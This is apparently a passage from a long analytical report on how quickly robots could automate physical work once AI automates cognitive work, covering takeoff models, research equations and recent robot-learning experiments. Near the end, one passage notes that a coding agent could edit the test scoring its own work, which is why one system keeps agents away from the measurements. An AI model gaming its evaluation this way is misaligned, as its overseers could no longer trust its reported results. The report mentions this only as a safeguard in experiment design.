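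Modeling human investment more carefully raises the lag from eight years to about 12, and letting AI contribute to the economy and to research on software and chips then lowers it to about five. The ratio stays at 10,000 throughout, so the lag depends on these modeling choices as well as on k.

Davidson's definition of a cognitive task covers anything that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that a plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, listening to it, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second. The definition excludes only the part of the work that needs a body. The software that controls a robot's hand therefore belongs to cognitive automation, and any remaining lag would come from hardware and production.

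The model has no robots to fill that lag. Machines and equipment do a fixed share of the economy's tasks, and neither people nor AI can take those tasks over. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold, though the full report puts it at about fourfold. The model's research sectors cover AI software and computer hardware. He notes in the Open Philanthropy summary that he does not model AI automation of research in general, so AI in the model can improve chips but not robot parts such as grippers.

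*GATE* includes physical work but doesn't distinguish it from any other kind. It ranks all labor tasks from simplest to most complex. Beyond a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do them all. Epoch lists not separating manual from cognitive tasks as a limitation, and explains that nobody has good measurements of the value of physical tasks or of the parameters a robotics sector would need.

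A user could get a lag from the model by assuming that physical tasks need the most compute. Barnett classified 34% of tasks as remote. If those are automated first and the full set of tasks spans a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, the physical tasks take up the last 66% of that range on a logarithmic scale. Automating all of them would then take about 440 times as much effective compute as automating the remote tasks alone (k ≈ 440). This is far below Bara's 10 million, but it isn't evidence against his figure, because it results from spacing the tasks evenly, which Epoch did for simplicity.

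### How money shortens the lag

Davidson uses fixed rules to set the growth of AI spending. For instance, once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, the labor going into software research starts growing by 25% a year. *GATE* instead derives spending from the choices of an imaginary planner, who divides each year's output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital in the way that is best for households over the long run.

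The tasks AI can't yet perform limit output, as in Barnett's pessimistic case. If those tasks were physical, the planner would have a strong reason to buy more computing power during the lag. Each round of automation also raises output, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

As long as computing is far from the limit set by waste heat, Epoch's equation for effective compute reduces to

g = s − δ + x

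where s is the growth rate of software efficiency, δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, and x is the rate at which new chips add to the existing stock. The default values at the start are 0.7 for s and 0.3 for δ. If new chips add to the stock at a rate of 50% a year, g is 0.9, and a k of 10 million gives a lag of 18 years. If they add to it at 100% a year, g is 1.4 and the lag is 11.5 years.

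Shortening those six and a half years would be expensive. Chip factories take about two years to build, and in *GATE* each chip costs more when the stock expands quickly. With the default settings, a chip costs almost four times as much when the stock grows 50% a year as it would without bottlenecks, and ten times as much when the stock grows 100% a year. Going from 50% to 100% growth therefore doubles the number of new chips but multiplies their total cost by more than five. Spending more on research also has a weak effect, since doubling the hardware research budget raises the growth of computing power per dollar from 27.5% a year to about 30%.

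So more spending shortens the lag in this structure, but much less than proportionally. The figures of 18 and 11.5 years are only illustrations, because the calculation holds s and x constant. In the full model, improvements in software and chips get harder to find and slow down as they approach a ceiling, which would lengthen the lag. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its general patterns and are not the organization's forecasts.

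### Bodies, data and research on robots

*GATE* calculates the number of AI workers on a task by dividing the computing power assigned to it by the amount each worker needs. This makes sense for translation, where a chip running a good program is in effect a translator, but roofing also requires a machine that can handle the tiles. The number of AI roofers therefore depends on how many suitable machines exist, which computing power doesn't determine. A compute threshold gives the same date for one robot that can tile a roof as for a million of them, so it omits the production lag.

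The first robot may not lack computing power, either. If a robot can do a job with a skilled person at the controls, as in remote handling of radioactive material, then better AI could plausibly do the job with the same robot, and a compute threshold is a reasonable way to forecast when. If the operator fails because the robot's fingers are too clumsy or can't feel the tile, more computing power won't fix the hand. Lee's objections about short battery life and frequent repairs apply no matter who operates the robot, so a higher value of g doesn't answer them.

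Data is another omission, as Epoch and Davidson both acknowledge. Epoch adds that it could matter most for tasks that involve a body or physical experiments, where data is especially expensive to collect. Language models could learn from existing text, but there is no comparable archive of what a hand feels as it tightens a bolt, so developers have to record it from people or robots, or simulate it. If a shortage of these recordings limits progress, doubling the growth rate of effective compute will not halve the lag.

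These models don't include robotics research. A modeler could represent a better method of training robots as a lower k. A tenfold reduction in k would shorten the lag by 11.5 years if effective compute grew by 22% a year, or by 1.4 years if it grew fivefold a year. But k is an assumption, so adding researchers would shorten the lag only if the modeler lowered k by hand.

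## How does a model make robotics a product of AI research?

A research-driven model has an equation for how research effort improves robots. If a forecaster raises the expected number or quality of AI researchers, the model gives an earlier date for capable robots, and the forecaster doesn't have to adjust the delay by hand.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument behind these models before the equations existed, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) opened the slides of *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with a passage from it. "Perhaps some areas, like robotics, might take longer to figure out by default," Aschenbrenner wrote, but once AI could do AI research, the automated engineers would remove the remaining bottlenecks themselves.

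*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* series, argues that AI can take over AI researchers' jobs before any robot works well, because those researchers work entirely on computers. He estimates that companies could then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, who would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He used to think robotics would delay everything else, but he now sees it as mainly an algorithms problem. Developers need better methods, such as simulation and synthetic data, to get around the shortage of robot data, and he expects the automated researchers to find these methods if people haven't already.

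He allows for at most "a few years of delay". Some of that time would go to solving the algorithmic problems and testing in the physical world, which is slower than testing in simulation. The rest would go to building the first robots, before robots can build the factories.

The weak step in Aschenbrenner's argument is his claim that robot hardware is well on its way to being solved, for which he gives little evidence. If Lee is right about worn-out joints, much of the remaining work is on materials and mechanics. The same AI could presumably do that engineering. But his estimate of a decade of progress in a year is for a field whose experiments run on chips, and it may not hold for hardware that has to be tested physically.

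Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a shorter delay in February 2026. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether robotics would be solved quickly after the arrival of what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Amodei uses the phrase for AI that has the intellect of Nobel Prize winners and can do digital work. Patel thought robotics would be solved quickly because a person can learn to operate today's robots remotely, while AI can't yet do it productively.

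Amodei replied that AI could acquire the skill by learning on the job as people do, or by training on many video games and simulated robots and generalizing from them. He expected AI to then become much better than people at both designing and controlling robots. On timing, he said "maybe tack on another year or two."

It isn't clear when his year or two starts. He was answering his own question about whether the robotics industry would also earn trillions of dollars, so he seems to have meant robots that customers buy, not just a prototype. He probably didn't mean robots that can do essentially all manual work. Earlier in the interview he guessed that AI might make the economy grow 10% to 20% a year, whereas Binder calculates that physical output could double roughly every year if machines did all the labor.

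Neither man calculates his delay. On its own, "another year or two" is a fixed lag, even though the reasons for it are about research. Calculating the delay from those reasons requires a rule for how much faster robots improve when more researchers work on them.

### The research equation

Growth economists have a standard equation for this. Applied to robots, it is

dR/dt = θX^λR^(1−β)

- R is robot quality, for instance the amount of useful work a robot does per dollar over its life. It describes a design, so it says nothing about how many robots exist.
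- dR/dt is how fast R improves.
- X is research effort, measured in human researchers or their AI equivalents.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ is how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for the same equipment.
- β is the strength of diminishing returns to research.

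Dividing both sides by R gives the growth rate of robot quality, θX^λ/R^β. As robots get better, R^β rises and the same team makes slower percentage progress. If λ is 1, the team must grow by a factor of 2^β each time robot quality doubles to maintain the same growth rate. That means 15% more researchers if β is 0.2, twice as many if β is 1, and almost nine times as many if β is 3.1.

Steady progress therefore requires growing research effort. For robot quality to grow at a rate g, effort has to grow at βg/λ. A forecaster can estimate the ratio of β to λ from the past growth rates of quality and effort, as economists usually do. If the number of robotics researchers had grown 10% a year while robots improved 20% a year, β would be half of λ.

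### From extra effort to a shorter design lag

Suppose robot quality must rise by a factor G before robots can do essentially all manual work. On the day of cognitive automation, AI multiplies research effort by m. Effort then keeps growing at its earlier rate, so after t years it is

X = mX₀e^(βgt/λ)

where X₀ is the effort just before that day. Multiplying the research equation by βR^(β−1) turns it into an equation for R^β:

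d(R^β)/dt = βθX^λ

Before AI joined in, robot quality was R₀ and grew at g, so θX₀^λ equals gR₀^β. Substituting both expressions gives

d(R^β)/dt = βgm^λR₀^βe^(βgt)

Adding up the progress from day zero to the time T at which R reaches GR₀ gives

G^β − 1 = m^λ(e^(βgT) − 1)

and solving for T gives the design lag:

T = ln(1 + (G^β − 1)/m^λ)/(βg)

If AI adds nothing, m is 1 and the formula reduces to ln(G)/g, which is the separate trend for robotics from the fixed-lag models.

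If robots must become four times as good (G = 4), have been improving at a continuous rate of 20% a year (g = 0.2), and λ is 1, the design lag without AI is 6.9 years. If AI multiplies research effort by ten, the lag falls to 3.4 years when β is 3.1 and to 0.8 years when β is 0.2. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody knows G and the values of β come from other fields.

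The two results differ because the boost from extra researchers wears off at different speeds. In both cases progress starts ten times faster than before AI, at 200% a year. By the time robots are four times as good, it has slowed to 22% a year with a β of 3.1, close to the original 20%, but is still above 150% with a β of 0.2. Over the long run, multiplying research effort by m makes robots m^(λ/β) times better than they would otherwise have been. For a tenfold increase, that is about 2.1 times at the higher β and 100,000 times at the lower one.

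A tenfold increase in research effort from AI can also be measured by how many years the field would have taken to grow that much without it. A β of 3.1 and progress of 20% a year imply that research effort was already growing 62% a year, so AI brings forward less than four years of growth. With a β of 0.2, effort was growing 4% a year, and AI brings forward almost 58 years of growth. A forecaster who chooses β and g separately should therefore check that robotics research has grown at the pace they imply.

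The result is also sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in effort speeds up progress only 3.2-fold at first. The design lag is then 5.1 years with the higher β and 2.4 years with the lower one.

Aschenbrenner expects a large loss of this kind in AI research. He thinks a million times more research effort would yield about ten times faster progress, because the automated researchers would have no more computing power for experiments than the people they replaced. This corresponds to a λ of about one-sixth in the equation. He considers tenfold conservative. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. The automated researchers would also have read about every earlier experiment.

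If robotics research converts effort at the same rate, then m^λ is 10 and the illustration applies to his case unchanged. Physical tests would replace computing power as the scarce input. Better planning could reduce the number of tests in robotics too, although even a careful engineer can't predict exactly how a new gearbox will wear without testing it.

The formula treats AI's contribution as a single jump, so it overestimates the design lag if the supply of AI researchers keeps growing. If research effort also doubles every year on top of its old growth after the initial tenfold jump, the design lag falls from 3.4 years to 2.1 with the higher β, and from 0.8 to 0.6 with the lower one. The reduction is larger with the higher β because the extra growth has more time to accumulate.

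The formula is also too optimistic because it holds β constant however good robots become. An electric motor that already turns 90% of its power into motion can become at most a ninth more efficient. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes the general point that returns to research eventually fall as a technology nears its physical limits, so rapid progress is one part of an S-shaped curve. If a robot four times better is close to what motors and batteries allow, the last part of the improvement could take much longer than T.

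### How quickly does research get harder?

Much of the literature uses the ratio r = λ/β instead of β. When the total research put into a technology doubles, its quality doubles r times, so a high r means weak diminishing returns. When λ is 1, β is 1/r.

Davidson and colleagues collected estimates of r for their 2025 slides. The conversions to β in this table assume that λ is 1.

| Field | r | β |
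|---|---|---|
| General productivity of the economy | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | 5 | 0.2 |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.825 | 1.2 |
| Other software | about 1.3 | about 0.8 |

The table has no row for robotics. The two values of β in the illustration come from the top of the table, 3.1 for the economy as a whole and 0.2 for chips. They are far apart because the same growth in research effort has produced far more improvement in chips than in the whole economy. After a fourfold improvement, keeping up the same pace takes 73 times as much effort if β is 3.1, but only 32% more if it is 0.2.

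The chip figure probably overstates what extra researchers would achieve. Forethought points out that an r of 5 reflects every input to chip research, including equipment. If thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs, the value for researchers alone is about 3, which corresponds to a β of 0.33. Forethought then doubles r because better chips also allow the training of more capable AI, and lowers the result to about 4 because easy improvements run out. The doubling wouldn't apply to robots in the same way, because improving a robot's gripper doesn't make AI more capable.

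Software estimates vary widely too. Forethought reports 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for training image classifiers and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. After adjusting for new capabilities and for scarce computing power, it cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. β could therefore be anywhere between about 0.3 and 2.5, even in a field where experiments are cheap and progress is fairly easy to measure.

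Aschenbrenner makes his own rough calculation for AI algorithms, which he says became about 100 times more efficient over four years while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Dividing the logarithms gives an r of 2, or a β of 0.5. But computing power for experiments also grew, which accounts for some of the progress, and work at other labs and universities contributed too. The calculation leaves out both factors, so it makes researchers look more productive than they were.

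One could try the same division for robots using the price series that Kording and Marinescu cite, which implies an improvement of about 5% a year. If research effort also grew 5% a year, β would be about 1, and if it grew 15% a year, β would be nearly 3. These growth rates for effort are invented, and price is a poor measure of quality. The actual growth rate of effort is missing, and estimating it would require counting robotics researchers over several decades and deciding whether to include people who design electric motors for cars.

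Uncertainty about β is probably correlated across fields. Forethought notes that if extra intelligence helps little with research, every feedback loop from AI to better technology is weaker. Then AI research would speed itself up less, cognitive automation would come later, and the design lag that follows would be longer. This correlation widens the range of dates for physical automation.

### When AI speeds up several fields at once

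So far, the forecaster has chosen the value of m. A fuller model calculates it from how much AI labor exists and what that labor can do. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build such a model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They base it on what they call an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes researchers in other fields more productive.

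The network includes software research, research on computer hardware, and general research that raises productivity across the economy. Each field has its own version of the research equation. The 2025 slides by the same team set out an earlier version, in which the supply of AI labor is

Z = S × c × h

where S is the quality of AI software, c is the number of chips and h is the quality of each chip. Doubling any one of them doubles AI labor. In a field where AI can do a share f of the tasks, effective research labor is

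X = L^(1−f)Z^f

where L is human labor and Z is the AI labor assigned to that field. If f is zero, only people count, and if f is 1, only AI does. In between, multiplying AI labor by a million raises effort by a factor of a million to the power f.

This structure contains the feedback loop that people call an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI does all software research and the stock of chips stays the same. Research effort is then proportional to S, so the research equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), every improvement speeds up the next one. With an r of 1.3, each doubling of software quality takes about 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than seven years in total. Economists call the date when this happens a singularity. The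 equations imply such a date, but in reality some physical limit would stop the process first. With the chess program's r of 0.825, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last and no singularity occurs.

Software research doesn't have to overcome diminishing returns alone, because better software can help design better chips, which supply more AI labor to software research. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. Their model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

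The 2025 version of the condition is simple enough to check by hand. Davidson and colleagues derive it by assuming that equipment wears out completely each period. With their estimates, rounded, it is

0.5f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5f_h > 1

Each f is the share of a type of work that AI can do: f_A for general research, f_Y for producing goods and services, f_S for software research and f_h for chip research. The multipliers for software and chips are their values of r. For general research, the multiplier is its r of 0.32 divided by labor's 60% share of income, because better technology raises output and some of that output goes into new equipment.

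Fully automating software research brings the total to exactly 1, the threshold for explosive growth. Automating 5% of everything else adds 0.325, more than three-quarters of it from chips, and raises the total to 1.325, so growth explodes. If AI does only 80% of software research, the total is 1.125, which is still above the threshold.

In their 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and there is 5% automation elsewhere.

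If only 80% of software research is automated, a lower r for either software or chips can prevent the explosion. The 2025 condition gives a total of 0.985 if software's r is 0.825 instead of 1, and 0.925 if chips have an r of 1 instead of 5. With complete software automation, the explosion still happens under either change alone. Someone who doubts that AI will take over the last fifth of AI research should therefore put much less weight on an early singularity.

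### Where robotics would fit

The model has no separate sector for robotics. Hardware means computer chips, and robots are implicitly part of general research and ordinary equipment. A forecaster who wants a date for capable robots has to decide where robotics fits in the network and how much of robotics research AI can do.

If AI can do none of the research outside software, f is zero in every other field and the effort there is just human labor. Even if software becomes a billion times better, chips, general technology and output continue at their old pace, because nothing in the equations links them to software. Robots would still need 6.9 years in the example. A research-driven model with f at zero outside software is therefore a fixed-lag model with a separate trend for robotics, in which faster AI progress makes the lag longer.

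Once f is above zero, it matters a great deal whether robotics resembles general research or chips. Suppose a million AI researchers work on robots for every human one. With G, g and λ as before, the design lag is

| Share of robotics research AI can do | Increase in effort | Design lag if β is 3.1, as in general research | Design lag if β is 0.2, as in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
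| 5% | 2-fold | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 17% | 10-fold | 3.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 33% | 100-fold | 0.9 years | 1 month |

The 5% row is a reason to be cautious about the six-year singularity. When AI can do only 5% of the tasks, a million AI researchers per person only double the effective effort, which saves about a year if robotics behaves like general research. In the simulation, AI labor eventually grows so large that even a 5% share produces enormous effort, but only close to the singularity, where the equations are least believable.

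Treating robotics as part of general research is more cautious than grouping it with chips. General research averages over many technologies, most of which have improved much more slowly than chips. Chips owe much of their improvement to repeatedly shrinking one kind of component, and there is no obvious way to do that with a gearbox. Grouping robotics with chips would also assume a feedback loop that may not exist. In the model, better chips immediately increase the supply of AI researchers, but better robots do so only if they build or run the chip factories.

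Forethought treats robots in this last way. It distinguishes improvements in software, improvements in chip technology and the production of more chips, and includes robots only in production. Once machines can build chip factories without people, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in robot technology makes growth accelerate. Forethought puts the chance that this loop alone sustains accelerating progress at roughly 80%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. But the loop begins with robots that can already do all the construction work, so forecasters can't use it to predict when such robots will arrive.

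A model could also split robotics between sectors. Software for controlling a robot might behave like other software, with a β near 1 and a large share of the work that AI can do. Hands, joints and batteries might behave like general research, with a higher β and more work that needs a laboratory. If a useful robot needs both, the slower part determines when the robot arrives. Aschenbrenner's claim that robots are mainly an algorithms problem implies that the hardware is already nearly good enough. If so, G for hardware is close to 1, and his estimate of a few years is plausible even if β for hardware is high.

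The simulation, with its 5%, is closer to the period just before cognitive automation, when AI has taken over AI research but not yet most other office work. A forecaster who starts in that period should begin with a low f for robotics and let it rise. After cognitive automation, AI can by definition do every research task that a person could do at a computer, in robotics as in other fields, so the 5% shouldn't be read as an estimate of what AI could do for robotics then. In Barnett's classification, about 34% of tasks in the whole economy can be done at a computer, and the share for engineers is presumably higher.

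Raising f to a third cuts the lag so sharply in the table partly because the model allows a huge quantity of work on some tasks to make up for a shortage of work on others. This would not be possible if every robot design needed simulation and bench testing in fixed proportions. If AI then took over a third of the tasks, the human researchers could all move to the other two-thirds, and total effort would rise by half at most, however many AIs there were. The design lag would be 6.3 years instead of 0.9 at the higher β, and 4.8 years instead of a month at the lower one.

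Aschenbrenner accepts this logic for the economy as a whole and for partial automation of AI research. He thinks bottlenecks would delay full automation of AI research by only a couple of years, because another generation of models would fill in the missing skills. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. Such fast automation is more plausible for AI research than for robotics, where some of the remaining tasks require a body. For example, a lab may need fairly good robots before it can automate the testing of better ones.

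## Which parts of robotics research can AI speed up?

A research-driven model needs a value for f, the share of robotics research that AI can do. Developing a new robot involves writing control software, building a simulation to train the robot in, collecting data from physical robots, designing the body, building prototypes and running them until something breaks. Software, simulation and most design work happen on a computer, so AI will be able to do them by the time cognitive work is automated. The rest needs a workshop, and each round of workshop work reveals problems that the designers then have to fix on their computers.

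### Control software

A robot's control program, or policy, turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much its model Claude helped people program a robot. Eight employees with little robotics experience, randomly split into two teams of four, spent a day trying to get robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed.

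Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, a task for which there were several methods and some wrong advice online. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot, but its operator had only occasional still images instead of live video. With one team on each side, a single skilled member could explain much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

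In the follow-up experiment, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Over three trials, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had got stuck connecting to the robot when it worked alone.

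Opus 4.7 was nineteen times as fast as novices with an AI assistant at one small part of robotics, getting an existing robot to work with existing software. It still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but controlled the push badly. The human teams had also failed to program this, though an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. The tasks didn't include low-level motor control or robot design.

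Other experiments have had AI train policies, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a formula called the reward scores the results. In 2023, a system called Eureka used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. More recent agents also write and revise the rest of the training code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that policies from one of these agents, RoboCoach, succeeded 68% of the time on four tasks with real robots in two labs, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared on a matching budget. Each task had only 10 or 18 trials. If both sets of policies had the same number of trials, the gap is between 1.6 and 2.1 standard errors, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

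Much of the labor in this stage is troubleshooting. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. Besides choosing settings for the training runs, the agent had to generate terrain, deal with simulator startup problems and keep four processors busy. An AI that can do this work saves a researcher's time even if its ideas are ordinary.

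*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the amount of research effort from the usefulness of each experiment. It describes a system in which a main agent manages the training of a policy and delegates work to temporary helpers. The human operator can leave because the system keeps records, recovers from crashes and promotes a policy only when measurements support it. On the one series of policies that Yu measured, the system didn't pick better versions than a person, so it increases only the amount of research effort.

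Yu also keeps the agents away from the measurements. An agent that can edit the training code may also be able to edit the test that scores its work, and then a rising score would not necessarily mean a better robot.

### Simulation

Thousands of virtual robots can practice at once without wearing anything out, so a good simulator lets researchers improve robots' skills by using more computing power. But a policy can exploit mistakes in the simulated physics and then fail on a real machine.

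HARBOR, another system that *When the World Is the Test Suite* covers, uses AI agents to write the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts. Its developers tested the policies on real robots, with ten trials for each of four tasks. Policies trained in the MJLab simulator succeeded in zero to two trials per task, while policies from three other simulators succeeded in four to nine. The training setup may account for some of the difference, but the developers still needed real robots to find out which policies worked.

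Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that data is the bottleneck in robotics and that automated AI researchers would help mainly by improving simulations. Models that generate video already have to predict how objects move, and better ones could give robots more realistic practice. The article leaves open how much training can happen in simulation and how easily an AI that is good at AI research would become good at robotics.

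More AI labor should shorten this stage a lot, since it consists of programming and physics. It could also shorten later stages, because a simulator can replace some of the tests run in the workshop. But a simulator needs correct values for things like the friction between a rubber fingertip and an oily bolt, and if a value is wrong, more programmers won't help until somebody measures it.

### Physical data

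In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on how developers usually collect data. A person steers a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. At 300 recordings of 20 seconds each, one task takes only 100 minutes to record, but 100,000 tasks would take more than 80 years of full-time work, not counting the time to put everything back after each attempt.

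AI researchers could shorten this by finding methods that learn from fewer recordings. They could also take over the supervision. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each robot in a fleet has its own coding agent. The system resets the scene, runs the policy and checks the result. The agent then revises the policy and tries again. The agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time on real tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie.

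This is better evidence than a result in simulation, because the robots had to deal with real friction and pins. Even without a person involved, each attempt still takes as long as the robot needs to do the task, so a thousand more agents wouldn't produce many more attempts without more robots. The method also suits tasks that a machine can easily reset and check. Putting pins back on a table is easy, but a robot learning to repair leaking pipes would need someone to keep making new leaks for it to practice on.

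Some companies work around the shortage of robots by recording people instead. Brooks cites reports that Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Video is much cheaper to collect than robot data, but it doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

### Bodies and prototypes

A designer can choose motors, draw parts and calculate loads at a computer, so AI can eventually do this work too. Chip design is a small precedent. *Inference Magazine* reports that AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges the components of a chip, cut the length of the wiring in one of Google's AI chips by 6.2%. This is useful, but much less than the improvement from a new generation of chips.

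Robot hands give some reason to expect slow progress. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry, although many labs have tried. Binder says good robot bodies are lacking because there was little point in building a general-purpose body without software able to use it. If he is right, few engineers have worked seriously on the problem and easy improvements may remain, but if Brooks is right, those improvements are gone and β for hands is high.

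The time it takes to build prototypes also limits how much AI can speed up design. An AI could order the parts and write the instructions for the milling machine, but the machine still has to cut the metal. If a redesign takes one week of thinking and five weeks of building, an AI that thinks instantly saves one week out of six.

Binder expects companies to get around this by building a range of plausible robots before the design is finished. They would put these robots to work, have the AI operators report what goes wrong, and correct the designs during a build-out that takes several years anyway. The design lag would then overlap with the production lag, though companies would have to scrap or refit many of the early robots.

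### Reliability

A 99% success rate is impressive in a laboratory but poor in a factory, where a robot that performs 1,000 operations a day would fail ten times a day. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. If each attempt takes a minute, that takes one robot 50 hours or a hundred robots half an hour. Automated checking like ENPIRE's would help a lot because no person would have to watch the attempts.

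Wear is harder to test quickly because it accumulates in each machine. Running 1,000 elbow joints for two days gives more than five years of total operation, but doesn't show what happens to a joint in its fourth year. Engineers can wear parts out faster with heavier loads or more heat, and AI might get better at predicting normal life from such tests. Engineers would still have to check the predictions against joints that had worn out at normal speed before trusting them.

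### Can a clever operator make up for a crude body?

Binder thinks existing robot bodies could do most of the work an economy would need to keep expanding its own industry, if the AI operating them were good enough. He took the occupations involved, such as those in construction, machine building and electrical equipment, and sorted their tasks by what it would take to automate them, using O*NET, the same job database that Barnett used.

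| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No body (remote work, or work no longer needed) | just over half |
| Operating a vehicle or machine, such as a crane | 6% |
| Looking, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit the machines. Another 32% is outdoors. The remaining 18% is in maintenance and repair occupations, which Binder considers the hardest to automate because no two breakdowns are quite alike. He guesses that if someone tried to automate everything today, machines would fail at a few percent of the tasks. These are mainly working by feel in places the robot can't see, threading cables and other floppy things, and the most delicate handling. Machines could do another, larger share only awkwardly, on equipment made for human hands.

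The 33% comes from a systematic classification, but the figure of a few percent is a guess. Binder says a rigorous estimate for construction would grade every task on a scale from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this. Few people have done anything similar for other technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for estimates of how long AIs with specified abilities would need to develop a specific technology. The only public example Epoch could think of was Binder's work on energy.

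Brooks disagrees about hands. He calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech because engineers first prepared the sound. They cut it into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using what telephone engineers had learned about which parts of the signal people need. Companies that train robots on video are betting that the motions alone are enough. Brooks thinks that human dexterity depends on touch, which relies on some 17,000 sensors in the skin of the hand, and that current methods don't try to reproduce this.

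Brooks has built humanoids since the early 1990s and sold thousands of them. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would bother with those when humanoids are about to take over. So he has unusual experience with humanoids, and also a commercial reason to be skeptical of them.

Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one but doesn't think most jobs need that much dexterity. People with numb fingertips are clumsy but can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable, farm and weld. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill, because its maker can bolt the drill to its arm. Where the work does depend on touch, engineers can often change the equipment, for instance by using connectors that align themselves.

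In 2025, Holson partly tested this disagreement by publishing a list of household tasks for humanoids that he judged too hard for current robots. They include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. According to Binder, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of the tasks within months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, which counts against the view that such chores need a humanlike sense of touch. But Brooks warns that a good video of one task is weak evidence that a robot can do similar tasks, and Holson has since posted a harder list that nobody has completed.

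Brooks and Binder are partly discussing different workplaces. Brooks asks whether a robot can do a person's job in unchanged surroundings, while Binder asks whether people could build new factories that machines can run. Robots might be able to run a new gearbox factory long before they can repair the plumbing in a hundred-year-old house. Physical automation includes such repairs, so Brooks's objection matters more for when physical automation arrives than for when rapid industrial growth starts.

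Binder also assumes that an AI able to do remote work could learn to operate robots. He points out that operating a robot can itself be a remote job, and argues that doing all remote work already requires spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job. People with these skills become passable at unfamiliar controls within hours.

*Project Fetch* gives some reason for doubt. Opus 4.7 was far faster than the human teams at programming the robot, but it couldn't get the robot to nudge a ball home, which the same people learned to do with a handheld controller. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Ilie and colleagues had the model write a program rather than use the controller. The result also doesn't refute Binder, because Opus 4.7 can't do all remote work. But it does show that an AI can be much better at programming a robot than at controlling one. A forecaster who dates cognitive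 automation only by when AI can do office jobs may therefore pick a date when AI still can't operate robots well.

The slow response of AI models is an easier problem. *SEAR* (2026) compares several ways of using seven AI models to control robots, on 330 simulated and five physical tasks. If the model chooses each command itself, the robot has to wait for its reply every time. The model can instead write a control program that runs without it. In *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026), a coding agent writes such a program by testing and revising it in simulation, and the finished program can respond to new observations without calling the agent. An AI that responds too slowly to control a robot directly in a fast task, such as catching a falling cup, might therefore still write software that can do the task.

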